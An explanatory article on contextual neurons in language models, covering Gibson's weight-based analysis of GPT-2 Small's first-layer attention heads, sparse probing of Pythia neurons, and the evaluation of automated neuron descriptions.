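# Contextual Neurons in Language Models

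## What is a contextual neuron?

A contextual neuron is a neuron in a language model whose activation depends on a broad property of the surrounding text, such as its subject or dialect, and not only on the current word. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It contains thousands or millions of neurons, each of which produces one number per word, called its activation. Researchers in interpretability (the study of what the internal parts of a network compute) try to find out what those numbers depend on.

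Neuron 704 in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models OpenAI released in 2019, is a good example of a contextual neuron. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found that it distinguishes Commonwealth from American English and is active on Commonwealth text. Words such as "favour" and "London" earlier in the passage raise its input, while "favor" and "Texas" lower it. The current word need not be British. For a second British-English neuron, number 300, Gibson replaced the word at each position with "the", left the rest of the text unchanged, and measured how much six attention heads (components that carry information from one position to another) added to the neuron's input. Both dialects spell "the" the same way, so any difference between a British text and a control text has to come from the surrounding words. The measurement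 covers only part of the neuron's input, not its final activation, and a neuron can stay inactive even when the surrounding words raise its input.

### How a neuron gets its input

A language model's tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments such as "isation"; GPT-2's vocabulary holds 50,257 of them. The model then looks up a vector of numbers for each token, called its embedding. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) explains that the starting vector in GPT-2 depends only on the token's identity and its absolute position. The vector for "the" at position 300 is therefore the same in a speech at Westminster as in one in Austin, so any information about dialect that affects a neuron at "the" must be added later in the network.

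The starting vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a running sum at each position to which every later component adds its output. Each layer of GPT-2 adds two outputs, first from a set of attention heads and then from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Before the attention heads and again before the MLP, a step called LayerNorm standardises the vector by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift.

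Attention heads are the only parts of the model that move information between positions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, split the work of a head into a query-key circuit and an output-value circuit. The query-key circuit fixes how much weight each position gets. One learned matrix turns the vector at the current position, n, into a query, and another turns the vector at every position up to n into a key. The score of a position is the dot product of the query with its key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. A function called softmax converts the scores into weights:

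weight of position i = exp(score of i) / [exp(score of 1) + … + exp(score of n)]

Dividing by the sum in the softmax denominator makes the weights add up to one. The output-value circuit determines what information the head moves to position n. It turns the vector at each position into a value, averages the values using the weights, and maps the average back into the residual stream at position n. A head that spreads its weights over fifty earlier tokens therefore adds a blend of those fifty tokens to the stream, so some information about "favour" can reach "the".

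An MLP neuron, by contrast, works at a single position. It has a learned weight for each entry of the normalised stream x, which together form a vector w, and a bias b. It computes

pre-activation = w · x + b

activation = g(pre-activation)

where g is the activation function. GPT-2 uses one called GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and flattens strongly negative ones to nearly zero. The neuron then adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. The first layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 such neurons.

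Because the residual stream is a sum, the neuron's pre-activation is also a sum if the LayerNorm scale is treated as constant, with contributions from the current token, its position, and each attention head. In an invented example, the token "the" and the bias together contribute −1, and the heads that spread their attention widely contribute +3 in a British passage and −2 in an American one. The pre-activations are then 2 and −3, which GELU turns into about 1.95 and almost 0, so the neuron is on in the British passage and off in the American one even though the token is the same.

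### Latents and superposition

Neurons can be described by what they respond to, separately from how they are wired. A latent is a property of the text that the network encodes, such as "about war" or "in French". Many papers call it a feature. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) define a feature as a property of the input that most people would recognise, though they acknowledge that the field has not agreed on a definition. A monosemantic neuron responds to exactly one latent, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. In the smallest model of Pythia, a suite trained by the research group EleutherAI, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that activates on "factors" after "prime", on the fragment "International Coven", and on a great variety of other strings.

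Polysemantic neurons follow from superposition, in which a network represents more latents than it has dimensions. If a layer of n neurons responds to many more than n latents, some neurons must respond to several. This causes interference, because activity in a shared neuron could come from any of the latents it responds to.

Superposition causes little interference between short fixed phrases. Only one two-word phrase can end at the current token, so the latents for two such phrases are never present together. Gurnee and colleagues show how a model can use this to detect the phrase "social security". Three neurons in one layer respond to it, and each also responds to many unrelated strings, but these strings differ from neuron to neuron. The sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed.

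Properties of a whole passage do not have this advantage. A text can be French, legal and formal at nearly every token, so a neuron shared between these properties would be subject to constant interference. Gurnee and colleagues therefore expected models to have dedicated neurons for such properties, and they found neurons that appear to fit. They do not claim proof, which would require defining what counts as French and then searching billions of tokens to rule out a rare second latent. The definition matters because their French neuron also responds to French names in text that is not French. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (Nordfors, 2026) reports much more mixing, with most neurons in the model Qwen3.8-27B responding to some blend of topic, language and relational pattern. However, the preprint does not disclose how its neuron maps were made, so the claim is hard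 to assess.

### Two definitions

Gurnee and colleagues define a "context neuron" as one that is active on most tokens inside a given context and on few outside it. For example, the keyword "return" occurs in many programming languages, but one neuron in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model is active on it only where the surrounding code is written in Go. A context neuron can be inactive on some tokens within its context, and many of the code neurons are inactive inside comments.

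Gibson uses the term "context-sensitive neuron" and defines it by where the neuron's input comes from. Six heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small average over many earlier tokens, and a neuron qualifies if it receives a significant part of its input from them. To test for this, Gibson estimates how much each token in the vocabulary, if present in the preceding text, would raise or lower the neuron's pre-activation through the six heads. The neuron passes if the twentieth largest of these amounts, ignoring the sign, exceeds 5.0. At least 100 of the 3,072 neurons pass.

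The definitions can disagree in both directions. In Pythia, a layer's attention heads and MLP work in parallel on the same input, so, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, a first-layer MLP neuron depends only on the current token. By Gibson's standard, it cannot be contextual. But if it responded to many typically French words, it would be active through much of a French text and seldom elsewhere, which nearly satisfies the behavioural definition. Tokens that French shares with other languages, such as commas or numerals, would show that the neuron doesn't use context, because its activation on them would be the same in any language.

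If "the" and the bias contribute −6 to the invented neuron instead of −1, a British passage still adds 3 through the heads, but the pre-activation is −3 and the neuron is inactive. It might then become active only at a few words whose own contribution is high. Gibson's criterion would still count it as contextual, because the surrounding text contributes as much as before, but the behavioural definition would not, because the neuron is inactive on most of the passage. Gibson's criterion also ignores the sign of the surrounding text's contribution, so it includes neurons that this text can only switch off. Gibson reports that for some neurons above the threshold, the strongest tokens are only "glitch tokens", odd fragments without a theme, so these neurons have contextual input but no context that anyone could name.

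Part of the disagreement comes from studying different layers. Gibson's analysis stops at the first layer, whereas Gurnee and colleagues found their context neurons predominantly in the middle layers, where connections are much harder to trace. Both still use the same test. They hold a token fixed ("return" for Gurnee and colleagues, "the" for Gibson), change the text around it, and check whether the neuron's input or activation changes.

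### Token, n-gram and positional neurons

Many neurons fail that test. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2024) sorts the neurons of OPT, a family of models with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters, by what determines whether they are active. OPT's activation function outputs zero for any negative input, so a neuron is active when its output is not zero.

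Voita and colleagues call a neuron a token detector if one to five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations and it is active at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens occurs. The largest OPT model has 5,351 token detectors, and the tokens that share a detector are mostly variants of one word. An n-gram detector responds in the same way to a run of n tokens. To find positional neurons, Voita and colleagues computed the mutual information between each neuron's activity and position, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. They kept the neurons that scored above 0.05. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten positional neurons divide the whole range of positions among them, regardless of what the text is about.

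We can compare how each type would behave on the sentence "The committee expects the social security budget to rise," which contains nothing distinctively British or American.

- A token detector for "budget" is active at "budget" and nowhere else, in any document.
- A detector for the two-token phrase "social security" is active at "security", because "social" stands before it. It would be silent in "national security".
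- A positional neuron for the first twenty tokens is active throughout if the sentence opens the document, and inactive if the sentence comes five hundred tokens in.
- A neuron for British English is active on most of the sentence, both occurrences of "the" included, if the sentence comes several paragraphs into a London newspaper article. In a Texan article it is silent.

If the sentence opened the document, the British neuron would have almost no context to respond to. It depends on evidence accumulated across words, none of which is essential, while the n-gram detector needs one particular neighbour. Gibson's post *Positional kernels of attention heads* makes the same distinction, between neurons sensitive to broad patterns and neurons sensitive to immediately adjacent tokens.

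The distinction between token neurons and contextual neurons is not always clear. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists a neuron whose positive examples include the English pronoun "it" and whose negative examples include various Russian nouns and pronouns. The neuron is tied to both a class of words and a language, so either label alone would describe only part of what it does.

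### Earlier finds

The best-known forerunner of contextual neurons is a sentiment unit that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever reported in April 2017 in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a network to predict the next byte in over 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which were favourable. One of the network's 4,096 units nevertheless tracked sentiment, rising and falling over the course of a review. A simple threshold on that unit classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units. When the researchers fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the network wrote correspondingly positive or negative reviews, although some of the negative ones still contained a positive sentence.

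The sentiment unit belonged to a recurrent network, which carries an internal state forward from one byte to the next, so the unit could build up its estimate over time. An MLP neuron in a transformer (the type of network used in GPT-2, Pythia and OPT) instead computes its value afresh at every position, from the information that attention heads have moved there. Unlike the 2017 result, contextual neurons in transformers therefore raised the question of how the context reaches the neuron.

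In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described examples in transformers, including a neuron that was active on Base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, and a family of neurons that each responded to the token "die" in a different language. The study by Gurnee and colleagues a year later was more systematic and covered over 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models. In 2024 *Universal neurons in GPT2 language models* examined which neurons reappear when the same model is trained again from a different random start. Only 1–5% met its threshold, and most of those fell into a few interpretable families. A neuron's index, and possibly its function, is therefore often specific to one training run.

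These searches all relied on recording activations over large amounts of text. Gibson needed only one ordinary text, to set typical values for the softmax denominators, and took everything else from the weights. The method found neuron 704 even though the neuron was not active anywhere on that text.

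## How are contextual neurons found by running text through a model?

To find a neuron for French, a researcher can run French and non-French text through a model and look for a neuron that is active on the French and inactive on the rest. Gurnee and colleagues did this using sparse probing. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a labelled property of a text from the model's activations, and a sparse probe uses only a few neurons, or just one. Researchers without labels can instead start from a neuron and read the texts on which it is most active.

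### How sparse probing works

The procedure begins with labelled text. For natural languages, Gurnee and colleagues took about 28,000 sequences of 512 tokens from the proceedings of the European Parliament, in nine languages. For programming languages, they took about 5,400 sequences from GitHub and labelled them with a code-recognition program, keeping only files it classified with more than 90% confidence. For text sources, they took about 8,400 sequences from nine parts of the Pile (the dataset on which EleutherAI trained the Pythia models), including Wikipedia, the Enron emails and US patent documents. They then turned each label into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a sequence is in French.

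They ran the sequences through the model and recorded each MLP neuron's activation at every token. Each sequence has only one label but hundreds of activations per neuron, so they averaged each neuron's activations over the sequence. For code, they left out the first 50 tokens because source files often open with a licence notice in plain English.

The next step is to choose at most k neurons from a layer. Trying every combination quickly becomes impossible. A layer of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model has 8,192 neurons, which already make about 33.5 million pairs. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ranked the neurons, most simply by

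score of neuron j = mean activation on French sequences − mean activation on all other sequences

and kept the 1,024 with the largest differences in each layer. They compared several ways of picking the final k from this shortlist. One was an exact search that can prove its choice is the best, though it was slow enough that they limited it to 50 neurons and one minute. With one neuron, the exact search did no better than the simple difference in means.

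Finally, they fitted a logistic regression to the chosen neurons. With one neuron, whose average activation is a, it has the form

probability of French = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βa + c)))

where training sets the numbers β and c. The probe predicts French when this probability exceeds one half, so a one-neuron probe is just a threshold on the neuron's average activation. Gurnee and colleagues trained separate probes for every layer and scored them on text they had held out of the training.

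### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose the held-out text consists of 900 sequences, 100 in each of nine languages, and a one-neuron probe for French gives these invented results:

| | French | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Probe predicts French | 88 | 22 |
| Probe predicts not French | 12 | 778 |

Precision is the share of the probe's French predictions that are correct, here 88/110 = 0.80. Recall is the share of the French sequences that the probe finds, here 88/100 = 0.88. F1 combines them:

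F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.88 / 1.68 ≈ 0.84

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, and it doesn't count the 778 correct rejections. Accuracy does count them, so a probe that never predicted French would be right 89% of the time.

An F1 of 0.84 is less impressive than it looks, because many neurons carry a little information about almost any property. Gurnee and colleagues found that the best single neuron scored about 0.83 and a neuron picked at random scored 0.57, averaged over models and features and taking the best layer each time.

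A neuron with high recall but low precision is active on the French sequences but also on many others, so it may be polysemantic or respond to something broader than French. A neuron with high precision but low recall may respond to something narrower, such as French nouns. Gurnee and colleagues found both patterns among grammatical neurons in the largest Pythia model. One neuron, found by probing for passive verbs, is active on every passive verb but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles. Another, found by probing for verbs, is active on most verbs but not on passive ones.

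Low precision can also come from the training. Gurnee and colleagues gave both classes equal total weight, so in the French example one missed French sequence would count as much as eight false positives. This weighting favours a threshold with higher recall and lower precision.

If a single neuron scores poorly but several together score well, the property may be in superposition or may be a combination of simpler properties. A model could identify living female footballers with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for football. Each would score poorly alone, even if all three were monosemantic.

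### What the probes found

Gurnee and colleagues probed seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for over 100 features. Most of these features, such as parts of speech, describe single tokens or short spans. Twenty-seven describe whole sequences: nine natural languages, nine programming languages and nine text sources.

A high average activation on French text doesn't show whether a neuron is active on all French tokens or only on French nouns. For the neurons that scored well, Gurnee and colleagues therefore examined activations at individual tokens and compared the same token in different contexts, as they did with "return" for the Go neuron. They give detailed results for a French neuron, a Go code neuron and a neuron for US Patent Office documents, each active almost only on tokens in its own context. They also show 21 other neurons, including language neurons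 in the 70-million-parameter model, code neurons in the one-billion-parameter model and source neurons in the largest. Setting the three main neurons to zero harmed predictions mostly within their own contexts, which supports the labels.

Context neurons are concentrated in the middle layers, and the Go neuron is in the seventh of sixteen. Gurnee and colleagues think the early layers mainly merge tokens into words and phrases. Recognising a language or a kind of document may also require collecting many small pieces of evidence.

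By contrast, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language neurons in two other models, Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B, concentrate in the early and late layers. It found this with both its own selection method and an older one called LAPE. This may not conflict with the earlier result. An early neuron might respond to typically Swedish word fragments, and a late one might help produce Swedish words. Either could count as a language neuron without passing the fixed-token test.

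Gurnee and colleagues reduced k from 256 to 1 in models of different sizes and measured how well the probes still performed. On average, larger models represented features with fewer neurons, and programming languages were among the features that became more concentrated. One of the two processes they suggest to explain this follows from the hypothesis that models learn features in order of how much each improves their predictions. Larger models would learn more of these features, so some contexts would get their own neuron only above a certain model size.

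The other process is splitting, where several specialised neurons replace a general one. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting online. A one-neuron probe for capitals would then score worse on the larger model, even though that model represents capitals in more detail. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a feature. Many other features stayed the same as models grew, or had their own neuron at some sizes but not others, with no clear pattern.

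### Why the negative examples matter

A probe only has to separate the positive examples from the negative examples the researcher included, so it can select a neuron that responds to something broader than the intended feature. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a search for a politician neuron. If the dataset contains only people's names, some of them politicians', a neuron for politics in general will pass because no negative example is political. Testing the neuron on "The Democratic Party" would reveal the mistake, but that phrase isn't in the data. If the negatives are random tokens instead, a neuron for people in general will pass because few random tokens belong to the names of non-politicians. A convincing test needs negatives of both kinds, names of non-politicians and political text that doesn't name anyone.

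Suppose a neuron is active on every sequence in French, Spanish, Portuguese or Italian and on nothing else. If the only negatives were English, it would look like a perfect French neuron. In the invented test set of nine languages, its precision would be 100/400 = 0.25 and its F1 would be 0.40. Gurnee and colleagues could rule out such a neuron because they included Spanish, Portuguese and Italian, but they did not include Romanian, so a neuron active only on French and Romanian would have passed. They also acknowledge that their sequences share a parliamentary style and similar topics, so a probe might be detecting style or topic rather than language.

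Precision depends on the number of negatives as well as their kind. The probe in the table wrongly accepts 22 of 800 non-French sequences, or 2.75%. If French made up 1% of the text instead of 11%, precision would fall from 0.80 to about 0.24 at the same error rate.

Gurnee and colleagues encountered this when they probed for the titles of scientific papers. One neuron distinguished title tokens from randomly chosen tokens outside titles with an F1 above 0.95, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section titles, which are too rare among random tokens to affect the score. The neuron did respond to something coherent, but "paper title" was too narrow a label for it.

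### Reading the strongest activations

Labels limit the search to properties someone thought of in advance. Researchers can instead run a large corpus through the model, save the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, and look for what those passages have in common. This is quick and can reveal contexts that nobody would have thought to label.

Reading only the examples that activate a neuron most strongly can also mislead. When Gurnee and colleagues ran 10 billion tokens through the smallest Pythia model, 16 of the top 20 examples for its polysemantic "prime factors" neuron were German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who read only those examples would have thought the neuron responded to one German word. The top examples also depend on the corpus.

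The top examples can also mislead readers about a contextual neuron, because its highest values tend to occur where the current token and the surrounding text both fit the context it detects. The top examples for a British English neuron might all end on words like "favour", and a reader could conclude that it detects British spellings. The neuron would be less active on "the" and "committee" in the same articles, so those examples might never make the list.

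One remedy is to average a neuron's activation separately for each token in the vocabulary. When Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that each seemed to respond to the names of athletes in a particular sport, most turned out to respond to anything about the sport, while the ice hockey neuron appeared to respond to Canada.

### Automatic descriptions

Reading examples by hand is slow, and GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe all of them. GPT-4 received passages that strongly activated a neuron, along with the activation at each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. To score the description, the researchers had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activation at each token of further text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and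 real activations, which is 1 for a perfect match up to scale and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

Most descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI's summary, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons are not very interesting. Descriptions written by humans were better than GPT-4's. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) notes that scores also fall in deeper layers. This is a drawback when looking for contextual neurons, if these are mostly beyond the first few layers.

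Descriptions of neurons often leave out the context. EleutherAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on "stop" only after "don't". The description "the word 'stop'" would have perfect recall because it covers every activation, but low precision because it also covers "stop" everywhere else. To check whether context matters, Bills and colleagues used a lookup table that predicts a neuron's activation from the current token alone. If the table predicts well, the neuron's activation probably doesn't depend on context. Comparing neurons with such baselines helped the researchers find less obvious neurons, including some for similes.

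Even the better descriptions are unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether GPT-2 XL neurons were active on all strings that matched their descriptions and on no others. Among the 0.6% of neurons with the most confident descriptions, precision was 0.64. The neurons also had little of the causal effect the descriptions implied.

There are problems with the score itself. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, separates the correlation r into two parts:

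r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w measures how well the predictions follow the activations within each passage, and r_b measures how well they follow the differences between passage averages. The quantity η² is the share of the variation in the real activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A prediction that assigns every token the average activation of its passage scores exactly η.

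For a contextual neuron, η should be large, because the neuron is active through some passages and inactive through others. A description such as "British English" could therefore legitimately earn a high score. But the scoring text combines passages from the top of the neuron's own list with random ones, so any method of telling the two groups apart will also score well. On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, Chen found that a rule predicting activity on the first five passages in each file, without using the description, scored 0.227, while GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160. Chen chose the rule after seeing the data, which inflates its score, but the result still shows that a modest score is weak evidence for a description. A simple safeguard is to repeat the scoring with descriptions shuffled between neurons and see whether the score drops sharply.

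Since 2023, researchers have changed what they describe and how they check their descriptions. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) report in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that much of the field has moved to sparse autoencoders because of polysemantic neurons. Sparse autoencoders are additional networks that represent a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Some newer methods give a neuron several descriptions instead of one. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes others that replace GPT-4 with a smaller model trained for the task, or that describe a feature using both the texts that activate it and the outputs it promotes.

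Evaluation has improved more slowly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests whether common metrics give a lower score when labels are missing and when there are extra ones. Many metrics fail, including those that use only highly activating text, those that combine top-activating passages with random ones, and the difference in mean activation. Gurnee and colleagues used that difference to shortlist neurons but judged the results by F1.

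Some recent work still uses weak tests. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, generates one description from up to five top examples and scores it by F1 against random negatives. Random negatives can make an overly broad description look accurate, as the politician case shows.

Automatic descriptions are informative, at least for features from sparse autoencoders. Chen removed the positional clues from ordinary passages and tested 49 such features on them. A commercial scoring model called Jev reached an average correlation of 0.331, compared with 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled.

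### What the methods require

Probing requires a list of contexts prepared in advance. Gurnee and colleagues had more than 100 labels, but none separated British from American English, so their probes could not have singled out a neuron like Gibson's number 704. Reading top examples requires no list, but the corpus must still contain the context. If it contains no British text, the top examples for a British English neuron will be whatever else activates it, and any description based on them will be wrong. Cost is less of an obstacle than it was. EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million sparse autoencoder features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 using earlier methods.

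Running more text through the model would not show how the context reaches the neuron. OpenAI lists this among the limitations of its neuron descriptions. They describe a correlation between text and activation but not the mechanism that produces it, so even a high-scoring description could fail on text unlike the text used to write it.

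## How does topical information reach a neuron in the first layer?

Information about a passage's topic can reach a first-layer neuron in GPT-2 Small through six of the layer's twelve attention heads, which spread their attention over many preceding tokens. Gibson shows that the combined output of these heads is approximately a weighted average of vectors, one for each preceding token. Each vector depends only on which token it is, and its weight depends only on how far back the token is. The neuron's input weights then turn this average into a single number, which is the six heads' contribution to the neuron's pre-activation.

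An exact formula for the six heads would be much more complicated, because LayerNorm mixes each token with its position and the softmax denominator makes each token's weight depend on every other token in the text. Gibson's derivation approximates both effects.

### Separating content from position

Before the first attention heads act, the vector at position i is the sum of e(x_i), the embedding of the token x_i that stands there, and p_i, a learned vector for the position. In GPT-2 Small each has 768 entries. Once LayerNorm has subtracted the mean, dividing by the standard deviation is the same as dividing by the vector's length and multiplying by √768. Gibson absorbs LayerNorm's learned scale and shift into the matrices that follow, so the key at position i is

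key_i = √768 · (e(x_i) + p_i)K / |e(x_i) + p_i|

where K is the head's key matrix and the bars stand for length.

The numerator of this fraction is the sum of a content part and a position part, but the denominator is a length that depends on both. If that length were the same for every token and position, the key would split exactly into content and position parts.

In GPT-2 Small, moving a token a few places hardly changes the length of the sum of its token and position vectors. This is because token vectors and position vectors are almost perpendicular (the cosine of the angle between them is below 0.15 at every position), and the length of the position vectors changes slowly along the text. Swapping one token for another changes the length of the sum more, by up to about 20% either way.

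Gibson takes advantage of this by adding and subtracting p_n, the vector for the current position n, in the top of the fraction. The key then splits into

key_i ≈ E(x_i) + P_i

E(x_i) = √768 · (e(x_i) + p_n)K / |e(x_i) + p_n|

P_i = √768 · (p_i − p_n)K / √(|p_i|² + C²)

The content part, E(x_i), is the key that the token would have at the current position, so it depends on the token but not on where the token actually is. The position part, P_i, corrects for the distance between i and n in the same way for every token. Computing P_i requires a length that doesn't depend on the token. Gibson gets one by applying Pythagoras' theorem to the position vector and a typical embedding length, C, which is halfway between the lengths of the shortest and longest embeddings.

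That typical length can be wrong by about 20%. This error matters little for nearby tokens, because p_i − p_n is small, and the split is exact at the current position. The approximation is worse for distant tokens, but most first-layer heads attend mostly to the last 50 or so tokens.

Gibson measured the approximation's error on 100 random texts from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, by comparing the attention weights computed from the true keys with those computed from the approximate ones. The comparison used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. For the six heads, this distance was typically about 0.05, so the approximation moves about 5% of the attention to the wrong positions. For example, the distance would be 0.05 if two tokens had true weights of 0.60 and 0.40 and approximate weights of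 0.55 and 0.45.

### Positional kernels

A key in GPT-2 Small has 64 entries, so a head's score for position i is q · key_i / 8, where q is the query. In the first layer, q depends only on the current token and its position, because no earlier layer has added anything about the surrounding text. Because the approximate key is a sum, the exponential of the score is a product:

exp(q · key_i / 8) ≈ exp(q · P_i / 8) × exp(q · E(x_i) / 8)

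The first factor depends on the position and the second on the token. Gibson rescales the first factor so that its values add up to one, and calls the result the positional kernel:

pos_i = exp(q · P_i / 8) / [exp(q · P_1 / 8) + … + exp(q · P_n / 8)]

The second factor is the content factor of the token:

c(x_i) = exp(q · E(x_i) / 8)

Putting both into the softmax formula gives

weight of position i ≈ pos_i · c(x_i) / D

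D = pos_1 · c(x_1) + … + pos_n · c(x_n)

Here D is the softmax denominator after dividing the numerator and denominator by the sum in the kernel's formula. Since the kernel's values add up to one, D is a weighted average of the content factors in the text. If every token were the same, the content factors would cancel and the attention weights would equal the kernel. The kernel therefore describes how the head weights positions before the tokens at those positions have any effect.

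Suppose a text has four tokens, with kernel values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and every token has a content factor of 1 except the third, which has 3. Then D = 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.6, and the attention weights are about 0.06, 0.13, 0.56 and 0.25. The third token's larger content factor raises its weight and lowers the other three weights, which stay in the proportions set by the kernel.

Strictly, each head has a different kernel for every current token and position. But Gibson found that the kernels depend only weakly on the current token and tend to shift with the current position while keeping the same shape, so we can treat each head as having a single kernel.

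### Which heads carry context

The kernels in the first layer come in three shapes. *Positional kernels of attention heads* sorts the twelve heads, numbered 0 to 11, as follows:

| Kernel | Heads | Positions it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 3, 4, 7 | The last five or so |
| Slowly decaying | 0, 1, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | Recent ones, with a gradual decline |
| Nearly uniform | 5, 11 | All earlier ones about equally |

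The local heads are suited to detecting fixed phrases. Their kernels move with the current position, so "social security" produces the same pattern wherever it occurs, and their steep decline with distance keeps faraway tokens from interfering. But five tokens are usually too few to reveal a topic. For example, most five-token stretches of a London newspaper contain nothing distinctively British.

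The nearly uniform heads cover enough text that they could in principle summarise a whole document. However, head 5 attends to earlier copies of the current token over this wide range, and the role of head 11 is uncertain.

Head 1, one of the slowly decaying heads, also attends almost entirely to copies of the current token, with more weight on nearby ones. When the current token is "the", it mostly averages over earlier occurrences of "the", which carry no information about the topic, so Gibson leaves this head out. Head 10 responds to copies too, but it spreads its attention fairly evenly over the other tokens, and Gibson keeps it.

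The remaining heads (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10) have kernels that decay roughly exponentially over about 50 tokens, or a couple of sentences, which is enough to take in several topical words. The content factors matter less in these heads than in the ones that detect copies or phrases. Gibson calls heads with a broad kernel and a weak dependence on content "contextual attention heads".

The name describes only part of what such heads do. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) uses sparse autoencoders to examine every head in GPT-2 Small and estimates that at least 90% of them have several unrelated roles. It also finds features for long-range context in attention layer outputs, which fits Gibson's account. However, a head that carries context for one current token may do something else for another.

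Heads of this kind appear in BERT as well as GPT-2. BERT is a Google model that reads the text on both sides of a word. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) describes very broad heads, especially in the lower layers, that typically give no single word more than 10% of their attention. The paper calls their output "roughly a bag-of-vectors representation of the sentence". Gibson's derivation makes a similar description precise enough to use in calculations.

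### Why the softmax denominators are stable

The formula for the attention weights still contains D, which depends on every token in the text. If D were constant, the weight of "favour" would depend only on its position and its own content factor, not on the other tokens.

There is a statistical reason to expect D to be nearly constant for a contextual head. Fix the current token and suppose that the preceding tokens are independent draws from one distribution, such as the word frequencies of legal prose. D is then a weighted sum of independent random quantities plus a fixed term for the current token. The variances of independent quantities add, and multiplying a quantity by pos_i multiplies its variance by pos_i², so

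Var(D) = S · Var(c)

S = pos_1² + … + pos_(n−1)²

where Var(c) is the variance of the content factor from one token to the next. The more evenly the kernel spreads its weight, the smaller S is.

With 50 equal weights of 1/50, S is 50 × (1/50)² = 0.02, so the standard deviation of D is √0.02 ≈ 0.14 times that of a single token's content factor. For a local head with five equal weights, S is 0.2 and the ratio is 0.45. The kernels of the six heads are not flat, but an exponential kernel that falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 25 tokens also has S ≈ 0.02, with 86% of its weight on the last 50 tokens.

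*Positional kernels of attention heads* measures a kernel's breadth by its effective token count, 1/S, which equals m when a head attends equally to m tokens. The published measure leaves the first few positions of the text out of the sum. A small effective token count removes the benefit of averaging, but the denominator could still be stable if the content factors hardly vary.

Gibson uses two standard inequalities to bound how often D can stray from its mean. Chebyshev's inequality needs only the variance of the content factor. For any distance t,

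P(|D − mean of D| ≥ t) ≤ S · Var(c) / t²

Hoeffding's inequality instead assumes that the content factor always lies between two limits, A and B:

P(|D − mean of D| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2t² / [S · (B − A)²])

Gibson's appendix omits the 2 in front of the exponential. Without it, the bound holds only for deviations in one direction, but the left-hand side includes both. The correction does not affect the argument, because the bound depends on S in the same way.

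Suppose D has a mean of 1, and the content factor has a standard deviation of 0.5 and always lies between 0.5 and 2.5. With S = 0.02, the chance that D is off by 0.5 or more is at most 2% by Chebyshev's inequality and about 0.4% by Hoeffding's. For a deviation of 0.25 or more, the limits are 8% and 42%, so Chebyshev's is more useful. Under the same assumptions, Chebyshev's limit for a deviation of 0.5 or more is 20% for the local head with five equal weights.

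Tokens in real text are not independent. Writers repeat words, and a passage of dialogue or a list can have an unusual mix of tokens for several lines. If the content factors of different tokens tend to be high or low together, their fluctuations cancel less completely. With 50 equal weights and a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of tokens, the standard deviation of D would be 0.34 times the one-token value, compared with 0.14 times if the tokens were independent.

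Even if the tokens are independent, the argument implies only that D stays close to its mean within one kind of text. Legal prose and sports reports could still have different means. The means will be similar if a token's content factor has little to do with its topic, because the average over one vocabulary will then resemble the average over another. Gibson checked this on real passages, because whether it holds for the model's input text can't be determined from the weights alone.

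Gibson again put "the" at the position of interest in each text and calculated D. In one check, Gibson followed individual texts from beginning to end. The denominators of many heads drift with position similarly in every text, so Gibson divided each by its average over 1,000 texts at the same position. The resulting ratios were moderately stable within each text, and in head 2 a passage of Java code settled at a clearly different level from the prose. This check covered only a few texts, partly because calculating D at every position takes a lot of computation.

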